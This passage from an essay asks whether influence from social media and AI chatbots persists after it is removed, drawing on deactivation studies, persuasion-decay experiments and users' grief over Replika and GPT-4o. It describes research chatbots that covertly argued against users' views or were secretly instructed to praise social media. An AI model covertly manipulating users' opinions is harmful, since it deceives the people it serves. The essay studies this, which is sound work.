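If that is right, the woman's opinions may last because the campaigner still talks to her every day, not because they have become fixed. Unlike the likely causes of Quebec's secularization, this influence would be easy to remove, because she could unfollow five accounts in a minute.

### Paying people to leave

Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The participants spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and felt somewhat better. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less and valued it less. A month's break therefore partly reversed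 a habit they had freely taken up.

A much larger experiment two years later did not reproduce the political result. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) offered users 150 dollars to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid a comparison group 25 dollars to stay off for one week. With 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, the experiment was large enough to detect small effects, but those on polarization, turnout and opinions of the candidates were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but that result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. Perhaps social media had less effect because the election dominated every other news source.

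The emotional benefit was also small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The participants were unusual, since about one in 200 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to join and were willing to leave for the money offered. People who could not imagine giving up Facebook presumably ignored the invitation.

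*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with AI assistants. The participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person, and their working hours did not change noticeably.

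Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Only a minority gave such replies, and about 42 percent of participants who commented on their social lives reported little or no change. Still, at least some people replaced AI with human company within days. Loneliness fell most among people who had held a ChatGPT account longest. If long use had weakened their ability to turn to other people, their loneliness should have fallen least, although even they had had only a few years to lose that ability.

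Two weeks after the block ended, the first group was still less lonely and reported using AI less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most participants evidently went back to ChatGPT, and the lasting effect was a modest change in how they felt. That effect is uncertain because about 30 percent of the original participants had dropped out by then and the result only narrowly passed the usual statistical test.

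### How quickly does persuasion by AI wear off?

Conversations with AI allow a cleaner test than feeds because a conversation has a definite end. In most of these experiments, people rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate it again. When researchers ask them again weeks or months later, much of the change has gone.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of British adults, found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect remained after a month. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an American experiment before the 2024 presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot moved Kamala Harris's voters almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump's voters 2.3 points towards Harris. Roughly a third of the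 effect persisted a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people were questioned again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give more of a small bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

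| Study | Time since the persuasion | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 14% |

The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If it kept shrinking by about 60 percent a month, almost none would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found a seventh of the original effect. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and AI models, but it suggests that most of the change from a conversation is temporary and that a small part may last much longer.

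The results of a later survey also depend on who answers it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations meant to weaken such beliefs. A month later, there was still a difference in general belief in conspiracies, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who had returned.

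One conversation is a poor model of daily chatbot use, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for months (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation that openly argued the point moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

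The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert version's effect grew over time. Four in ten users never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, and users who had more such conversations were no more persuaded. Users of this version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less keen to keep using it. On this evidence, covert persuasion in ordinary use might leave little to reverse. But a company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, and a feed selects everything its users see, while this chatbot tried to persuade users only when one topic came up.

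The same project also tested what happens when the influence is removed. Before the main experiment, researchers instructed some users' chatbots to praise social media and others to give a balanced account. They then deleted the instructions but let users keep the same chatbots. The difference between the two groups' opinions shrank without anyone arguing the other side, from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and about 0.02 after nine, which is indistinguishable from zero.

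Most of these questions concern opinions on policy, which change more easily than values. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines moral leanings, which are closer to values. In one study, people talked with a chatbot designed to judge actions either by moral rules or by their consequences, and their own leanings moved in the same direction. By a later follow-up, the shift towards rules had only partly faded, and the shift towards consequences had not faded significantly. But each group had only about 60 people, and a moral leaning on a questionnaire may not affect how someone treats a neighbour.

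### When a companion changes or disappears

People react much more strongly to losing a companion than to losing a feed. In 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed its erotic roleplay feature. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study of what users then wrote on Reddit. They expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health, and some said that their companion's whole personality had gone. In a related survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, car or game character. A pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more.

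Something similar happened with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. Another user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, strongly enough that OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o that February.

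These protests suggest that companies cannot always easily undo what they have introduced. OpenAI could replace a model overnight, but doing so made some of its customers miserable, and for a time it gave way. Users who resist losing a product they chose and love are an obstacle unlike any that an atheist state left behind when it fell.

Public posts, though, come from the people who cared most, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 British adults chosen to resemble the general population. They adjusted an AI model's internal workings to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user, and had each person talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

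At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, especially in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Some of that was probably politeness, but people who had talked to the AI only once were much less likely to do it. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. A month with the friendlier versions increased people's desire for future AI companionship but did not measurably improve their mental health or social lives.

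Kirk and colleagues measured these feelings as access was ending, so they did not measure how long the longing lasted. Another study suggests that such attachments often lapse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Of the 439 who answered a second survey about a year after the first, 108 no longer used any chatbots. The true proportion could be higher or lower, since almost two thirds of the original participants did not reply.

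### Attachment and values

How much people miss a product doesn't show how much it changed them. One person may grieve for their Replika but have the same opinions and friends as before they installed it, while another may forget X within a week of leaving but keep the view of Ukraine they picked up there. The protests over GPT-4o are strong evidence that users were attached to the model, but they do not show that it changed anyone's values. None of these studies compared users' values before they started using a companion with their values long after they lost it.

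The closest measurement again comes from Kirk and colleagues. After a month with the friendlier versions, people were more inclined to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation did not have this effect on beliefs about consciousness. Nobody yet knows whether such beliefs survive the loss of the companion, but if they do, they would be a lasting cultural change.

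The GPT-4o users also never had to live without AI. When they lost that model, they could use its successor the same day, though many of them disliked it. Their distress shows how hard it is to replace a particular companion, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could go back to relying on friends and relatives for what the companion had done.

### Weeks, adults and individuals

A few weeks is a very short time to test for cultural change. A six-week study of Mass attendance in Quebec in the early 1960s would probably have found little, even though attendance collapsed a few years later. Small effects could also add up over years without being visible after seven weeks on X or eight weeks with a chatbot. People who leave a feed might keep their opinions for the first seven weeks but lose them after a year.

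The experiments were also done on adults, who had older habits to fall back on. A child who has confided in a chatbot since the age of eight may have no such habits, and taking away the chatbot would not create them. Experiments on adults cannot detect losses that occur from one generation to the next, which is how most of Western Europe's religious decline happened.

Removing a feed from one person may have different effects from removing it from everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled the effect of a chronological feed on a whole debate and found that it made the debate less segregated, which experiments on individuals had missed. Allcott and colleagues warn that closing Facebook or Instagram altogether could change how people get information and what news organisations cover.

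Leaving a service can also be harder when others stay, so studies that pay individuals to leave may underestimate how well people would manage if everyone else left too. But the ChatGPT users who turned to relatives for recipes needed relatives who could cook. If everyone had asked AI instead for twenty years, fewer people might be able to help.
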